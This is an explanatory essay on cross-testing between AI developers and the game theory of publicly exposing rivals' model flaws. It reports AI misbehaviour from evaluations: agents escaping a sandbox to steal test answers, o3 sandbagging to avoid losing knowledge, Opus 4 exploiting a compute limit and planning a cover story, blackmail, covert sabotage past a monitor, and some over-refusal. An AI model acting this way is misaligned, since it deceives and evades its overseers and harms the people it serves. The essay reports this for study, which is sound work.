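# Could competing AI developers be induced to publicly expose each other's models, and what equilibrium would result?

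## What is being proposed, and by whom?

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable AI models of their time. In 2026 they include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Elon Musk's xAI and a few Chinese companies. They mostly test their own models for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, decide for themselves whether the results permit a release, and choose what to tell the public. Since August 2025, several people who founded or run these companies have proposed giving part of that work to someone else. Some would give it to an independent body, and others to the developer's competitors. Under Musk's proposal, a competitor that found a flaw would make it public if nobody fixed it. Whether competitors would do this, and what would follow if they did, depends mostly on incentives.

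### How a developer tests a model, and why people doubt the result

An evaluation is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. To test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, a developer might ask it a long list of questions about laboratory work and compare its score with trained biologists' scores. To test whether the model can break into computers, the developer gives it a practice network inside a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) and records how far it gets. A test harness is the software that feeds in the tasks, logs the output and computes the score.

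In red-teaming, people or other models play the attacker and try whatever they can think of until the model gives help it should refuse or does something its developer did not want. The result is a set of specific attacks that worked, rather than the number an evaluation gives. The developer then publishes some of both kinds of result alongside the model, in a report usually called a "system card".

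Much of this happens without an outside check. CNA's *Musk proposes peer review for frontier AI models in Economist interview* describes companies as relying largely on voluntary commitments and internal testing while governments work out what to do. One worry is that developers stop seeing the flaws in their own models, which Musk compares to an author proofreading his own book. Another is overfitting. If a developer keeps adjusting a model until it does well on a known set of tests, the model may have learned the tests and little else. A third worry is financial, since the people reading the scores work for a company that falls behind its competitors if the model is delayed.

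These worries need different remedies. A new tester helps with blind spots and overfitting even if nobody publishes the findings, but does much less about financial incentives, because the developer can keep the findings private and release the model anyway. Addressing those incentives requires someone other than the developer to be able to publish.

In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI models escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to get the test's answers. OpenAI acknowledged in late August that it had detected signs of abnormal activity by its agents as early as May, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *les IA les plus avancées cherchent "à échapper à leurs contraintes"* (2026). It is unknown whether an outside tester would have spotted more than OpenAI did. But an outsider who had seen the signs in May, and was free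 to publish them, could have warned people before July.

### Competitors as testers

In August 2025, Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, called for AI companies to test their rivals' models for safety flaws (cross-testing). He presented this as collaboration, speaking to TechCrunch as OpenAI and Anthropic jointly published the results of an exercise in which each had briefly opened its models to the other. OODA Loop's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* gives his reasoning: millions of people now use these models every day, so the industry needs a way to set a common safety standard despite competition for money, staff and users.

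Musk proposed a stronger version in an interview that The Economist recorded on 20 July 2026, before OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and published on 23 July. He said developers should hold a call every few weeks to discuss safety problems and give each other a week or two of early access to new models. *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports Musk's view that "competitors can keep each other honest" this way, and that officials without deep technical knowledge would struggle to judge whether a model is fit for release. He wanted government to act only when a company leaves a serious warning unanswered. *Elon Musk Warns Of AI Risks* (Asianet Newsable) adds that he wanted Chinese developers in the scheme, with testers reporting risks to both the US and Chinese governments.

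He returned to the idea on 14 September, speaking remotely to the All-In Summit in Los Angeles. This time he named his own company, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three or four leading Chinese firms as participants, according to Swissinfo's *Elon Musk llama a los gigantes de la IA a probar mutuamente*. With eight or nine companies taking part, each new model would face seven or eight outside teams before release. The teams would check whether the model helps with biological or nuclear weapons and whether it deliberately deceives. They would work through an API, which lets one company's software send requests to another company's model and read the answers without getting a copy of the model.

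It is easy to misread the "test harness" in this plan. La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos*, drawing on CNBC's report, has competitors applying "a" harness to each other's models, which sounds like one common exam. Musk's own words, as Swissinfo quotes them, have each company running its own harness on everyone else's models, and Infobae's *Elon Musk destaca a Anthropic frente a OpenAI* (2026) describes the plan the same way. The difference matters. A single exam would become one more thing to overfit to, whereas seven unfamiliar ones are much harder to train for. Musk then weakened his own point a little by suggesting that companies release their testing tools as open source, a detail from the abridged transcript that 李, in *马斯克提出AI安全新思路*, provides. A developer can practise on an exam that anyone can download. (It could still work if the companies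 opened the software and kept the questions to themselves.)

A tester that finds a problem tells the developer, gives it a chance to fix the problem, and may go public if it does not. Security researchers follow a similar practice for software bugs, called coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the maker privately and publish after a fixed period. If developers also had to make repairs within the one or two weeks of early access, they would have little time. Musk also suggested that the prospect of lawsuits or prosecution would make a rival's warning risky to ignore.

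Musk also answers the commercial objection that a competitor with early access could record thousands of the model's answers and train its own model on them, a practice known as distillation. According to 李, he says such copying would leave traces in the access logs, and auditors could look for them. That may deter crude attempts. But honest safety testing also produces thousands of requests and stored answers, and auditors would find any traces of copying only after the competitor had the answers.

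Musk cited as precedent the American film industry, which set up its own ratings system to keep government censors away. The comparison supports self-regulation in general better than it supports his plan, because a board attached to the studios' trade association rates the films, rather than the studios rating each other's work. Musk also admitted, according to La Nouvelle Tribune, that nobody could impose such an arrangement on China, although more than a third of the list is Chinese. The government backstop is not very solid either. La Tercera reports that President Trump dismissed fears about AI as a hoax on the day of Musk's talk, and that his economic adviser Kevin Hassett said the next day that the private sector was the right place to deal with them.

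Musk said that the competing companies had not accepted his proposal. He conceded that peer review might be imperfect but argued that it would make finding problems far more likely.

Mustafa Suleyman, who leads model development at Microsoft, called for coordination on the same day, but he was proposing something different from Musk. He told Herrera (2026), in *‘Now's the time’ for top labs to coordinate on safety*, that coordination means "disclosing how capable your models are to responsible third parties". Those third parties would not be competitors, and the disclosures need not include the models' flaws. He came closer to cross-testing in November, when he backed a call from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for common limits on AI development. Microsoft ran its MAI-2 Base model on a test set belonging to OpenAI and published the score with OpenAI's permission, as IT之家's *微软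 AI 负责人苏莱曼：支持 OpenAI 提高透明度的倡议* reports. But Microsoft was testing its own model, and the score measures a capability, how well the model predicts text.

### Outsiders as testers

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published a rival design on 14 July, nine days before Musk's interview. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes his "Frontier AI Standards Body" as an industry-funded, federally overseen organisation to which developers would submit models before release. The reviews would start as voluntary and could become binding rules about who may sell the most powerful systems. Hassabis based the design on FINRA, the self-regulatory body that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. The body would write and update its own tests for cyberattack skills, biological risk and deceptive behaviour, according to Webull's *Elon Musk Just Agreed With Google*. Sam Altman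 of OpenAI, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and even Musk praised the proposal. Critics fear that the largest companies would write rules that only they can afford to follow, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants the government to have more power over AI than either man does. Axios reports that he favours a federal agency, modelled on the one that certifies aircraft, with power to block releases from its first day. His essay of 12 September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, also committed Anthropic to letting independent evaluators work inside the company permanently, with access like an employee's, to check its safety practices and report incidents. This needs no new law, and Altman said that OpenAI would do the same, according to Financial Express' *Microsoft AI chief backs slower development calls after OpenAI’s ‘Hugging Face’ incident*.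 A third-party evaluator is an organisation that tests models it did not build and does not sell; one that works inside a developer on these terms is an embedded evaluator.

An embedded evaluator can see the training process, the internal logs, and test results left out of the system card, none of which a competitor can see through an API. A competitor has staff who build such models for a living and a commercial reason to keep looking. Suleyman told Herrera that developers had discussed embedded evaluators for years without settling who counts as neutral, what the evaluators would do, when they would start, or how regulators fit in. Musk posted "Dario is right" after the essay came out, but 李 reports that he later explained he was agreeing about the size of the danger, not endorsing any particular scheme.

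### Four arrangements that people confuse

Proposals for AI labs to test each other's models can involve very different arrangements. The quickest way to tell them apart is by who can cut off the tester's access and who can stop the tester from publishing.

| Arrangement | Who tests | Who controls access | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private cross-testing | A rival | The tested developer | The tested developer; the rival has promised to keep quiet |
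| Agreed joint publication | Rivals, usually each testing the other | Each developer, for its own model | Both, so either can refuse |
| Unilateral exposure by a rival | A rival | The tested developer before release; hardly anyone after it | The rival alone |
| Exposure through a third-party evaluator | An independent organisation | The tested developer, unless a law compels access | The evaluator, within any contract it signed |

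Exposure means that a developer, or an evaluator it supports, publishes a safety flaw in a named rival's model. Private cross-testing is therefore not exposure, however many flaws it finds. AI developers have generally not done even private cross-testing. Six large companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, share information about vulnerabilities and threats through an association called the Frontier Model Forum. But Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that they do not share unreleased models with one another, and that xAI is not a member.

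When two developers agree to publish jointly, they reveal flaws to the public, but only those that both are willing to disclose. The exercise that prompted Zaremba's call worked this way.

Unilateral exposure needs nobody's consent once a model is on sale. A competitor can open an account like any other customer, and the maker can do no more than close it. If the maker has released the model's weights (the numbers that make it run), it cannot cut off access. The Chinese developer of Kimi K3 released that model's weights in the summer of 2026, so anyone can download it and test it for as long as they like.

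A third-party evaluator may work without any involvement from rivals, as in Amodei's scheme, but a rival could also pay the evaluator, lend it a harness or tell it where to look. The evaluator's independence depends a good deal on the exact terms it agrees to, since a developer that grants access can also ask to read the report first.

Musk's plan combines features of two rows of the table. A rival would need the developer's permission to test a model before release, as in private cross-testing, but the rival would decide whether to publish the results, as in unilateral exposure. A developer that signs up therefore grants a competitor access and gives up its veto over publication. Because the scheme is voluntary, the developer can withdraw access the first time the competitor embarrasses it, so the plan works only if developers want to keep taking part after being embarrassed.

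### A little game theory

Game theory is the standard tool for working out what people will do when the result also depends on what others do. Only a few of its terms are needed here, and an example with two bakers is enough to explain them.

Two bakers have shops on the same street, and each knows that the other has mice. Every month, each decides whether to tell customers about the other's mice. The bakers are the players, and each one's payoff is the profit they make given what both decide.

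Suppose first that customers who hear about mice in one bakery go to the other, unless they have heard about mice there too, in which case some of them go to the supermarket. A baker who tells customers about the neighbour's mice gains customers if the neighbour keeps quiet, and wins back some of those lost if the neighbour tells too. Each baker does better by telling, whatever the other does, so both tell, and both end up poorer than if neither had spoken. Neither could do better by being the only one to go quiet. A set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone is called a Nash equilibrium. All the players can be worse off in an equilibrium than they would be under a different set of choices.

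Now suppose that only the customers' reaction changes, and a report of mice in one bakery makes them avoid every bakery on the street. A baker who reports a neighbour then loses customers too, so silence on both sides becomes a Nash equilibrium.

The bakers are also playing a repeated game, in which the same players face the same choice many times and can respond to each other's earlier moves. A baker who would gain from exposing the other this month may still hold back for fear of retaliation in later months. Two bakers can keep quiet this way for years without discussing it. The equivalent among frontier developers is mutual silence, in which no developer publishes flaws in its rivals' models, with or without an agreement. Customers are not players, and their health affects the bakers' decisions only through sales.

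Developers have frequent opportunities to expose each other's models. Quiroz-Gutierrez counted new models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI within one month in the summer of 2026. After each release, the other three companies could test the new model and decide whether to publicize what they found.

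## How far have developers exposed each other's models so far?

Developers have made little use of these opportunities. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in the summer of 2025 and published the results. In 2026 their lawyers worked on a contract for more tests, but there is no public sign that either company signed it. Anthropic has also tested rivals' models outside any such exchange, though it ran the same tests on its own models and published all the results together.

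### The exercise of summer 2025

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran in-house safety tests on the other's models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reported Anthropic's results on 27 August, and OpenAI (2025) reported its own the same day. Newer models have since replaced all six models involved, so the scores are mostly of historical interest. The terms the two companies agreed to, and what they left out of the exercise, are better evidence of how far rivals will go in exposing each other's models.

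Anthropic tested two general-purpose models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, which work through a problem in text before they answer. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. All six models were already on sale and the testers reached them through the public API, so either company could have done much of this testing without asking the other. Each company also tested its own models for comparison.

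Neither company could have got past the other's safety filters alone. Developers surround a model with separate software that blocks some dangerous requests and answers, and each company relaxed part of that software for the other's testers. This let the testers see how safe the model itself was. It also gave the tested company a ready reply to any embarrassing result, which is that safeguards left out of the test might have stopped the misuse. Bowman and colleagues say this about many of the misuses they saw in OpenAI's models.

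The companies exchanged results before publishing to reduce the chance of serious misunderstandings. Each could therefore dispute the other's findings while it still held unpublished findings about the other. It is not publicly known whether either company softened or dropped any findings at that stage.

OpenAI and Anthropic tested only released models, without the extra instructions and filters of the ChatGPT and Claude apps. Anthropic could not see the private text in which OpenAI's reasoning models work through a problem, whereas OpenAI could read Claude's reasoning and quoted it at length. Anthropic also skipped o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because it did not work with Anthropic's testing software.

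The timing probably also made publication less damaging for both companies. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in early August, after the tests and before the reports, so when the public learned how GPT-4o had behaved, OpenAI could point to a newer model and claim large improvements in misuse, hallucination (making things up) and sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery). Anthropic did the same on a smaller scale, reporting significant progress on misuse in Claude Opus 4.1. The exercise is therefore weak evidence of what either company would do if it was about to launch a model and a rival found a flaw in it.

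### What Anthropic found

Anthropic did most of its work with an automated auditor, a variant of Claude Opus 4 built to help without the usual refusals. Anthropic gave the auditor 250 short instructions, each describing a situation to explore. For each conversation, the auditor invented a setting, often with files and simulated colleagues, and then played the user with the model under test. The scores are averages over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns.

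The ordinary Claude Opus 4 then graded the conversations, nearly always without information on which model it was grading, and Anthropic's staff reviewed results by hand. The choice of situations was fairly arbitrary, so Bowman and colleagues say that the absolute scores mean nothing and only clear gaps between models are informative.

Anthropic criticized OpenAI mainly over misuse. When given background instructions that encouraged compliance, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped simulated users who wanted to buy nuclear material, make methamphetamine or bombs, or plan attacks on sporting events. A plain request was usually enough, though the auditor sometimes had to retry or offer a thin excuse, such as research.

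In one conversation, the auditor posed as a partner at a wealth-management firm that wanted more income from fees. GPT-4.1 proposed moving much of a 68-year-old widow's money into leveraged funds, cryptocurrency and other expensive products, although she had said that volatility worried her. It calculated that the firm's annual fees would rise from about 0.97% of her money to between 2.6% and 3.2%. It then drafted reassuring phrases for the partner to use if she objected.

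Claude Opus 4 did many of the same things as the GPT models but resisted more, and Claude Sonnet 4 was about as cautious as o3. o3's caution also led it to refuse harmless work in about 4% of these deliberately extreme scenarios, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4.

Every model except o3 had some trouble with sycophancy. In the worst cases, which were especially common with GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's own Opus 4, the model began encouraging a user who seemed delusional. It would usually suggest at first that the user seek help, then start to agree after the user had ignored this a few times. Even o3, when told to emphasise empathy, went along with a simulated cancer patient whose suspicions about an oncologist had grown into a conspiracy theory involving several murders, and never suggested that the patient might be mentally unwell.

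Anthropic's models did worse than OpenAI's on other measures. Opus 4 was modestly more likely than any other model tested to report apparent wrongdoing to outsiders without being told to. The Claude models were also much better at covert sabotage in SHADE-Arena, a set of tests in which a model must complete an ordinary task and a secret harmful one without alerting a second model monitoring it. Bowman and colleagues attribute most of that gap to Claude's greater general competence with their testing software.

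The software also disadvantaged OpenAI's models in the main audit. Anthropic had written it for Claude, and it made OpenAI's models type their tool requests as ordinary text instead of using OpenAI's own mechanism. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with this format in about 6% of all conversations. Bowman and colleagues think this made their tests of deception and self-preservation, for which they published no scores, less reliable but had little effect on the results for misuse and sycophancy.

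The summary at the top of Anthropic's report is more favorable to OpenAI than some of the detailed results. It describes o3 and o4-mini as aligned as well as Anthropic's models or better overall, but the body of the report places o4-mini with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in a group that did worse on many measures. Anthropic also ran a second automated auditor 50 times on each model, without giving it a list of situations to follow. OpenAI's models were somewhat easier to misuse in these tests too, and this time o3 did no better than the Claude models, so its earlier good result on misuse depended partly on which auditor was used.

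### What OpenAI found

OpenAI's tests covered obedience to the right instructions, resistance to trickery, factual accuracy and scheming. The first area concerns conflicts between instructions. A business that builds a product on a model gives it standing instructions (the "system message"), which the model is supposed to put above whatever a user types. In one test, OpenAI hid a password in the system message and tried to talk the model into revealing it. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored a perfect 1.000. In longer conversations where users pressed the model to break its standing instructions, the Claude models did best, slightly ahead of o3.

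Claude models did less well against jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into giving help it should refuse. OpenAI took 60 forbidden questions and disguised each in about 20 ways, for example by translating it or adding distracting instructions. The disguise that worked best on Claude was asking how people had done something in the past. Claude scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini. But after reading many of the apparent failures, OpenAI's staff concluded that most of this gap came from mistakes by the automatic grader, which often marked a polite redirection as compliance. OpenAI published this correction, although the raw scores alone would have made its rival look worse.

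The hallucination results are harder to read as a win for either side. OpenAI asked the models factual questions, many about real people, and did not let them look anything up. The Claude models refused as many as 70% of the questions in some of these tests, so they rarely stated anything false. On the questions about people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers, but it also made more up. GPT-4o did better than either of OpenAI's reasoning models. On a separate set of short questions, o3 and the Claude models had roughly the same ratio of right to wrong answers. Someone who wants a model to admit ignorance would prefer Claude on these results, and someone who wants an answer to most questions would prefer o3. (With web search switched on, current models at the time found the questions almost trivial.)

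To test for scheming, OpenAI worked with Apollo Research, a third-party evaluator, on 13 scenarios that put a model under pressure to deceive. In one, a model can have a restricted tool if it promises a supervisor not to use it, and then faces a situation where using it would produce a much better outcome. OpenAI ran each scenario 100 times and recorded how often the model misbehaved. Overall, it found almost no difference between its own models and Anthropic's. o3 and Sonnet 4 misbehaved least often, while o4-mini and Opus 4 with reasoning on did poorly.

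OpenAI published unflattering examples from both companies' models. Its own o3 planned to answer some questions wrongly because it believed that a high score would lead its developers to remove some of its knowledge. Opus 4 used a loophole to exceed a limit on computing resources and, when challenged, planned an explanation that would avoid admitting this. OpenAI thought o3's reasoning was easier to monitor because o3 was usually explicit about planning to lie. Some models also guessed that they were being tested, which makes their good behaviour harder to interpret.

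Almost all of these scenarios came from OpenAI's earlier attempts to expose faults in its own smaller reasoning models. Its tests of conflicting instructions reused conversations that human testers had used to find weaknesses in particular models. Tests built this way are good at finding the weaknesses they were built around but may miss those in a rival's models. Both companies warned that their results did not support precise comparisons between their models.

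Each company found real faults in the other's models, published faults in its own, and said where the other did better. They may have done so out of scientific honesty, or because each had the other's report before publishing its own and knew that an unfair attack would invite one in return. The published results are consistent with both explanations.

The companies drew different lessons about repeating the exercise. OpenAI found the tests mostly straightforward to run and wanted standard software to make the next round easier. Bowman and colleagues said the coordination took substantial logistical work and expected joint testing to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing. According to Dataconomy, Nicholas Carlini, one of the Anthropic researchers, told reporters he would like such exercises to happen more regularly. By then, Anthropic had withdrawn OpenAI's access to Claude in a dispute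 that Zaremba called unrelated.

### The contract of 2026

On 21 September 2026, a week after Musk's talk in Los Angeles, The Information reported that the two companies had nearly reached a legally binding agreement to test each other's models. Other outlets soon gave conflicting accounts of what happened to the agreement.

Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models* and Rai's (2026) *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* both described the talks as ongoing, and Rai added that the details could still change. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, wrote that the companies had reached the contract stage and then abandoned the deal "for unknown reasons", a phrase he took from The AI Daily Brief's summary of the reporting.

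The original report, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*, suggests that the talks took place months earlier. Its headline is in the past tense, and its opening lines place the idea in "the recent past", before OpenAI's run of security incidents. Korean broadcaster SBS's *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진* says lawyers were working to finalise the agreement early in 2026. A person familiar with the talks said it was unclear whether the companies had concluded it before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. Both companies declined to comment. 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试* describes the talks as under way in its headline, but its text dates them to earlier in the year.

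The claim that talks are still under way therefore seems to come from a mistake of tense. It is quite possible that the talks were abandoned, which would explain why nothing more has come of the contract, but the evidence is second-hand. The source does not know whether a deal was concluded, and has not said that it collapsed. Ehsan suggests that lawyers might have hesitated over the legal risk Musk described, because a rival's written warning could become evidence in a lawsuit. This is Ehsan's own reasoning, and nobody involved has confirmed it. SBS mentions Amodei's worry that cooperation between leading companies could break antitrust law. A group of paying subscribers did bring an antitrust class action on 20 September, after several AI executives had called for slower AI development, but that was too late to have affected negotiations early in the year.

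As of December 2026, no public report confirms that OpenAI and Anthropic have signed a contract to test each other's models. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said in September that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*), but that work may not include testing each other's models. In November, OpenAI announced testing agreements with four independent evaluators, none of them a rival developer (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). OpenAI and Anthropic could have a confidential contract, since neither has denied one, but any such contract has produced no public findings.

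The reported terms are modest. Each company would have received API access to the other's commercial models, but not its unreleased ones, and would have promised not to keep the other's data. The access would have been similar to that in 2025, but making the promises enforceable in court and barring testers from keeping data would have been new.

The ban on keeping data seems meant to prevent distillation, but it could also weaken exposure. If Anthropic found a serious flaw, deleted the conversations and published a description, OpenAI could deny that the flaw existed. Anthropic would then have to find it again, possibly after OpenAI had changed the model. The problem would be more serious if "data" includes the record of a failed test, which is unclear from the published accounts. It is also unclear whether either company could publish what it found. If not, the contract would have created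 only private cross-testing.

The contract also would not have covered the models that caused the most alarm in 2026, the agents that broke into Hugging Face. SBS notes that these agents were unreleased, so Anthropic would have had no right to test them. Musk's proposal would allow earlier access, a week or two before launch, but that may still be too late for a model that does damage during its developer's own tests.

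### Testing a rival without an agreement

A developer can avoid this negotiation by testing a rival's public models and publishing the results itself. Anthropic did this in 2025 when it studied agentic misalignment, where a model working on its own chooses to do something harmful that nobody asked for. It tested 16 models from several developers, including its own, in invented situations designed to elicit such behavior. Some models blackmailed people, leaked confidential documents or, in the most artificial case, blocked emergency medical care for a dying opponent.

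Anthropic's models did not perform clearly better than OpenAI's. Bowman and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 was roughly level with the various Claude Sonnet models on concerning behaviour overall, and that GPT-4o was similar to or slightly better than Claude Haiku 3.5, a smaller Anthropic model. In altered versions of the scenarios, o3 resorted to blackmail in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%, but these figures are not directly comparable with the others.

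Anthropic built the scenarios around weaknesses it already knew about in Claude, which probably made its own models look worse than a neutral set would have. Models that avoided the expected misbehaviour often did something else wrong that the standard count missed. For these reasons, Bowman and colleagues advise against using the results to rank models, and instead treat them as proof that every model tested will misbehave in these ways under some prompts.

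This is an unusually mild form of exposure, because Anthropic reported the same problem in its own models as in its competitors' models. That warns customers but gives them little reason to switch developers, so a study like this may do the public some good while bringing its publisher little or no extra business.

Such studies are also becoming easier to repeat. Anthropic made its scenarios and the SHADE-Arena tests available to other developers and outside evaluators, and later released Petri, an open-source tool that automates audits like those in the 2025 exercise. Bowman and colleagues consider open release easier to scale than direct coordination between companies. Rivals, universities and newspapers that want to expose a model can now start with ready-made tools.

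Researchers at rival companies have also publicly criticised xAI's safety practices, but that is different from publishing a test of its model. The table lists the main arrangements so far, including the independent assessments that OpenAI announced in November. Whenever a developer published test results for a rival's model, it also published results for its own models.

| Case | Who tested | Who consented | Who published | Was the target named? |
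|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint exercise, 2025 | OpenAI and Anthropic, each testing the other's models and its own | Both | Each published its own findings on the same day | Yes |
| Agentic misalignment study, 2025 | Anthropic, testing its own models and rivals' | No rival's consent is on record | Anthropic | Yes |
| Draft contract, 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic would have tested each other's commercial models | Both negotiated; no signature is known | Nobody | No findings are public |
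| Independent assessments of OpenAI, announced November 2026 | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire | OpenAI | Reports were still to come when OpenAI announced the scheme | Yes, OpenAI named itself |

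## When does it pay a developer to expose a rival?

A developer that cared only about profit would publish a rival's failures and leave out its own, but even that might not be profitable. Other developers would also pick up some of the rival's customers, and bad news about one model could make people warier of all of them.

It helps to start with a single round, in which each developer decides once and nobody can retaliate later. Suppose also that the public believes whatever the exposer publishes. The exposer then gains a share of the diversion, which is the custom that leaves the exposed developer and goes to its rivals. Against this, it suffers from spillover, the loss that exposure of one developer causes to all the others through lost trust or new rules. It also has to pay for the testing and publishing. So:

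exposer's net gain = D/(n − 1) − S − C

Here D is the diversion, n is the number of developers, S is the spillover that each unexposed developer suffers, and C is the cost of testing and publishing. Dividing D by n − 1 assumes that customers who leave the exposed developer spread evenly across the others.

The formula leaves out the harm to other developers and, as with the bakers' customers, any benefit to people who would otherwise have relied on an unsafe model.

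The numbers in this example are illustrative, not estimates for any real company. Each developer earns 100 per model release if no one is exposed. Exposure costs the target 60, of which 45 goes to rivals. The other 15 disappears because some customers use AI less or stop using it. Every other developer, including the exposer, loses 10 to spillover. Testing and publishing cost the exposer 5.

### Two developers

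If A and B are the only developers, the exposer gets the whole diversion and gains 45 − 10 − 5 = 30. When A exposes B and B stays silent, A earns 130 and B earns 40. When they expose each other, each gains 30 from its own publication and loses 60 from the other's, so each earns 70. (This assumes that the effects simply add up.)

| | B stays silent | B exposes A |
|---|---|---|
| A stays silent | A earns 100, B earns 100 | A earns 40, B earns 130 |
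| A exposes B | A earns 130, B earns 40 | A earns 70, B earns 70 |

If B stays silent, A earns 130 by exposing B and 100 by staying silent. If B exposes A, A earns 70 by exposing B and 40 by staying silent. Exposing is therefore A's dominant choice, the best one whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both expose and each earns 30 less than if neither had. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the first version of the story about the bakers.

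Each exposure costs the two companies a combined 30: 15 in customers who leave the market, 10 in spillover and 5 in expenses. The companies together get nothing in return, but customers might benefit, since some of them were about to buy a flawed model.

This result holds under fairly large changes to the numbers. Silence becomes the better choice only if spillover rises from 10 to more than 40, or diversion falls from 45 to less than 15. If the industry had only two developers, and the public believed what they published, it would be hard to explain why they were not constantly exposing each other.

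### Why more rivals can mean more silence

With five developers, four share the diversion, so the exposer gets only 11.25. It loses 10 to spillover and 5 to expenses, which leaves it 3.75 worse off than if it had said nothing. The three bystanders also receive 11.25 each and lose 10 each, but they have no expenses, so each gains 1.25. Every developer would therefore rather be a bystander, and none exposes a rival.

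| Number of developers | Diversion received by each rival | Exposer's net gain | Each bystander's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45 | 30 | No bystanders |
| 3 | 22.5 | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| 4 | 15 | 0 | 5 |
| 5 | 11.25 | −3.75 | 1.25 |
| 9 | 5.6 | −9.4 | −4.4 |

Each of the five developers would therefore keep quiet about the others' models even without an agreement or fear of retaliation, so a competition authority could not infer collusion from their silence.

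With three developers, exposing a rival is profitable, but letting someone else do it is more profitable. Suppose B and C both know about a flaw in A's model, and that a second publication of the same flaw changes nothing. B should publish if it expects C to stay quiet, and otherwise stay quiet and save the 5. There is also an equilibrium in which each publishes with a probability of 60%. Publishing then earns 7.5 for certain, and silence earns 12.5 with a 60% chance, which also averages 7.5. In that equilibrium there is a 16% chance (0.4 × 0.4) that neither publishes, although either would have gained by doing so.

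With nine developers, the most that Musk's plan seems to involve, even the bystanders lose when the flaw is exposed. "Free-riding" is no longer quite the right word, because nobody in the industry wants the flaw exposed.

With five developers, exposure is unprofitable only because the diversion is split among many rivals and there is also a spillover of 10. Exposure would still pay with as many as nine developers if there were no spillover, and the two-developer case shows that it can pay even with a spillover of 10.

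The even split is probably the least realistic assumption here. One of five developers would profit from exposing a rival if it picked up more than a third of the diversion. If most businesses that leave OpenAI go to Anthropic, the two are close to the two-developer game, however many other developers there are. The developer's size also matters. A newcomer with a tenth of the usual sales might lose only 1 to spillover, and would then need just over 6 of the 45 to profit.

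The example also assumes that a developer exposes one rival at a time. If it exposed all four at once, its own model would be the only unexposed one the rivals' customers could switch to. But people who had just read that four of the five leading models were unsafe might not trust the fifth.

### Sabotage in contests

Economists have studied much the same problem in contests, where people spend effort to win a prize and cannot recover it if they lose. Konrad (2000), in *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests*, considered lobbyists who can strengthen their own case or weaken a particular rival's. He concluded that sabotage occurs mainly when there are few contestants.

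*Sabotage in Contests* (Amegashie, 2013) explains why nobody sabotages rivals when there are enough contestants. A lobbyist who weakens a rival shares the benefit with everyone else still competing, but he keeps the whole benefit of improving his own case. As the number of contestants grows, each one's share of the benefit from sabotage shrinks.

Konrad's lobbyists compete for a prize that one of them will win however much they damage one another. AI developers have an extra reason to stay silent, because exposing a rival's model can shrink the market for AI models.

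Chowdhury and Gürtler (2015), in *Sabotage in Contests*, define sabotage as a deliberate and costly act that damages a rival's chance of winning. This definition is broad enough to include publishing a true fact about a rival's unsafe product. One of their examples is an advertising campaign by Progresso, an American soup brand, which pointed out that 95 of Campbell's soups contained the flavour enhancer MSG. Citing a press report, they attribute a 4–5% fall in Campbell's US soup sales to the campaign. They do not say how much of the lost sales went to Progresso, which a developer would need to know when deciding whether to expose a rival.

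This literature also suggests who would expose whom. In the models that Amegashie reviews, contestants usually direct most of their sabotage at the strongest rival, who is the biggest threat. He also cites a study of 1,422 judo fights before and after a rule change that made it less risky to break up an opponent's attack by unsporting means. Weaker fighters used the tactic more, and stronger fighters were more often its victims. Among AI developers, the equivalent would be a company in fourth place testing the market leader's model. The leader has more customers to lose, so D is larger, and the company in fourth place has less business of its own to lose from spillover.

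### Evidence from elections

Election campaigns are a convenient test of the theory because researchers can count the attacks and the number of candidates varies. *Negative Advertising and Political Competition* (Gandhi, Iorio and Urban, 2016) studies American primaries, in which members of one party compete to become its candidate for the House, the Senate or a governorship. Its main sample is 343 primaries from 2002, 2004 and 2008 in which candidates advertised on television. Coders had watched the ads and recorded whether each one attacked an opponent.

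Gandhi and colleagues mostly counted only candidates who won at least 10% of the vote, since the serious contenders could ignore the rest. With two such candidates, 41% of ads contained an attack, compared with 18% with three, 17% with four and 12% with five or more, though the last figure comes from only 5,672 of about 575,000 ads. Most of the drop comes with the third candidate. This fits the formula, in which a third player halves the attacker's share of the diversion and each later one reduces it by less.

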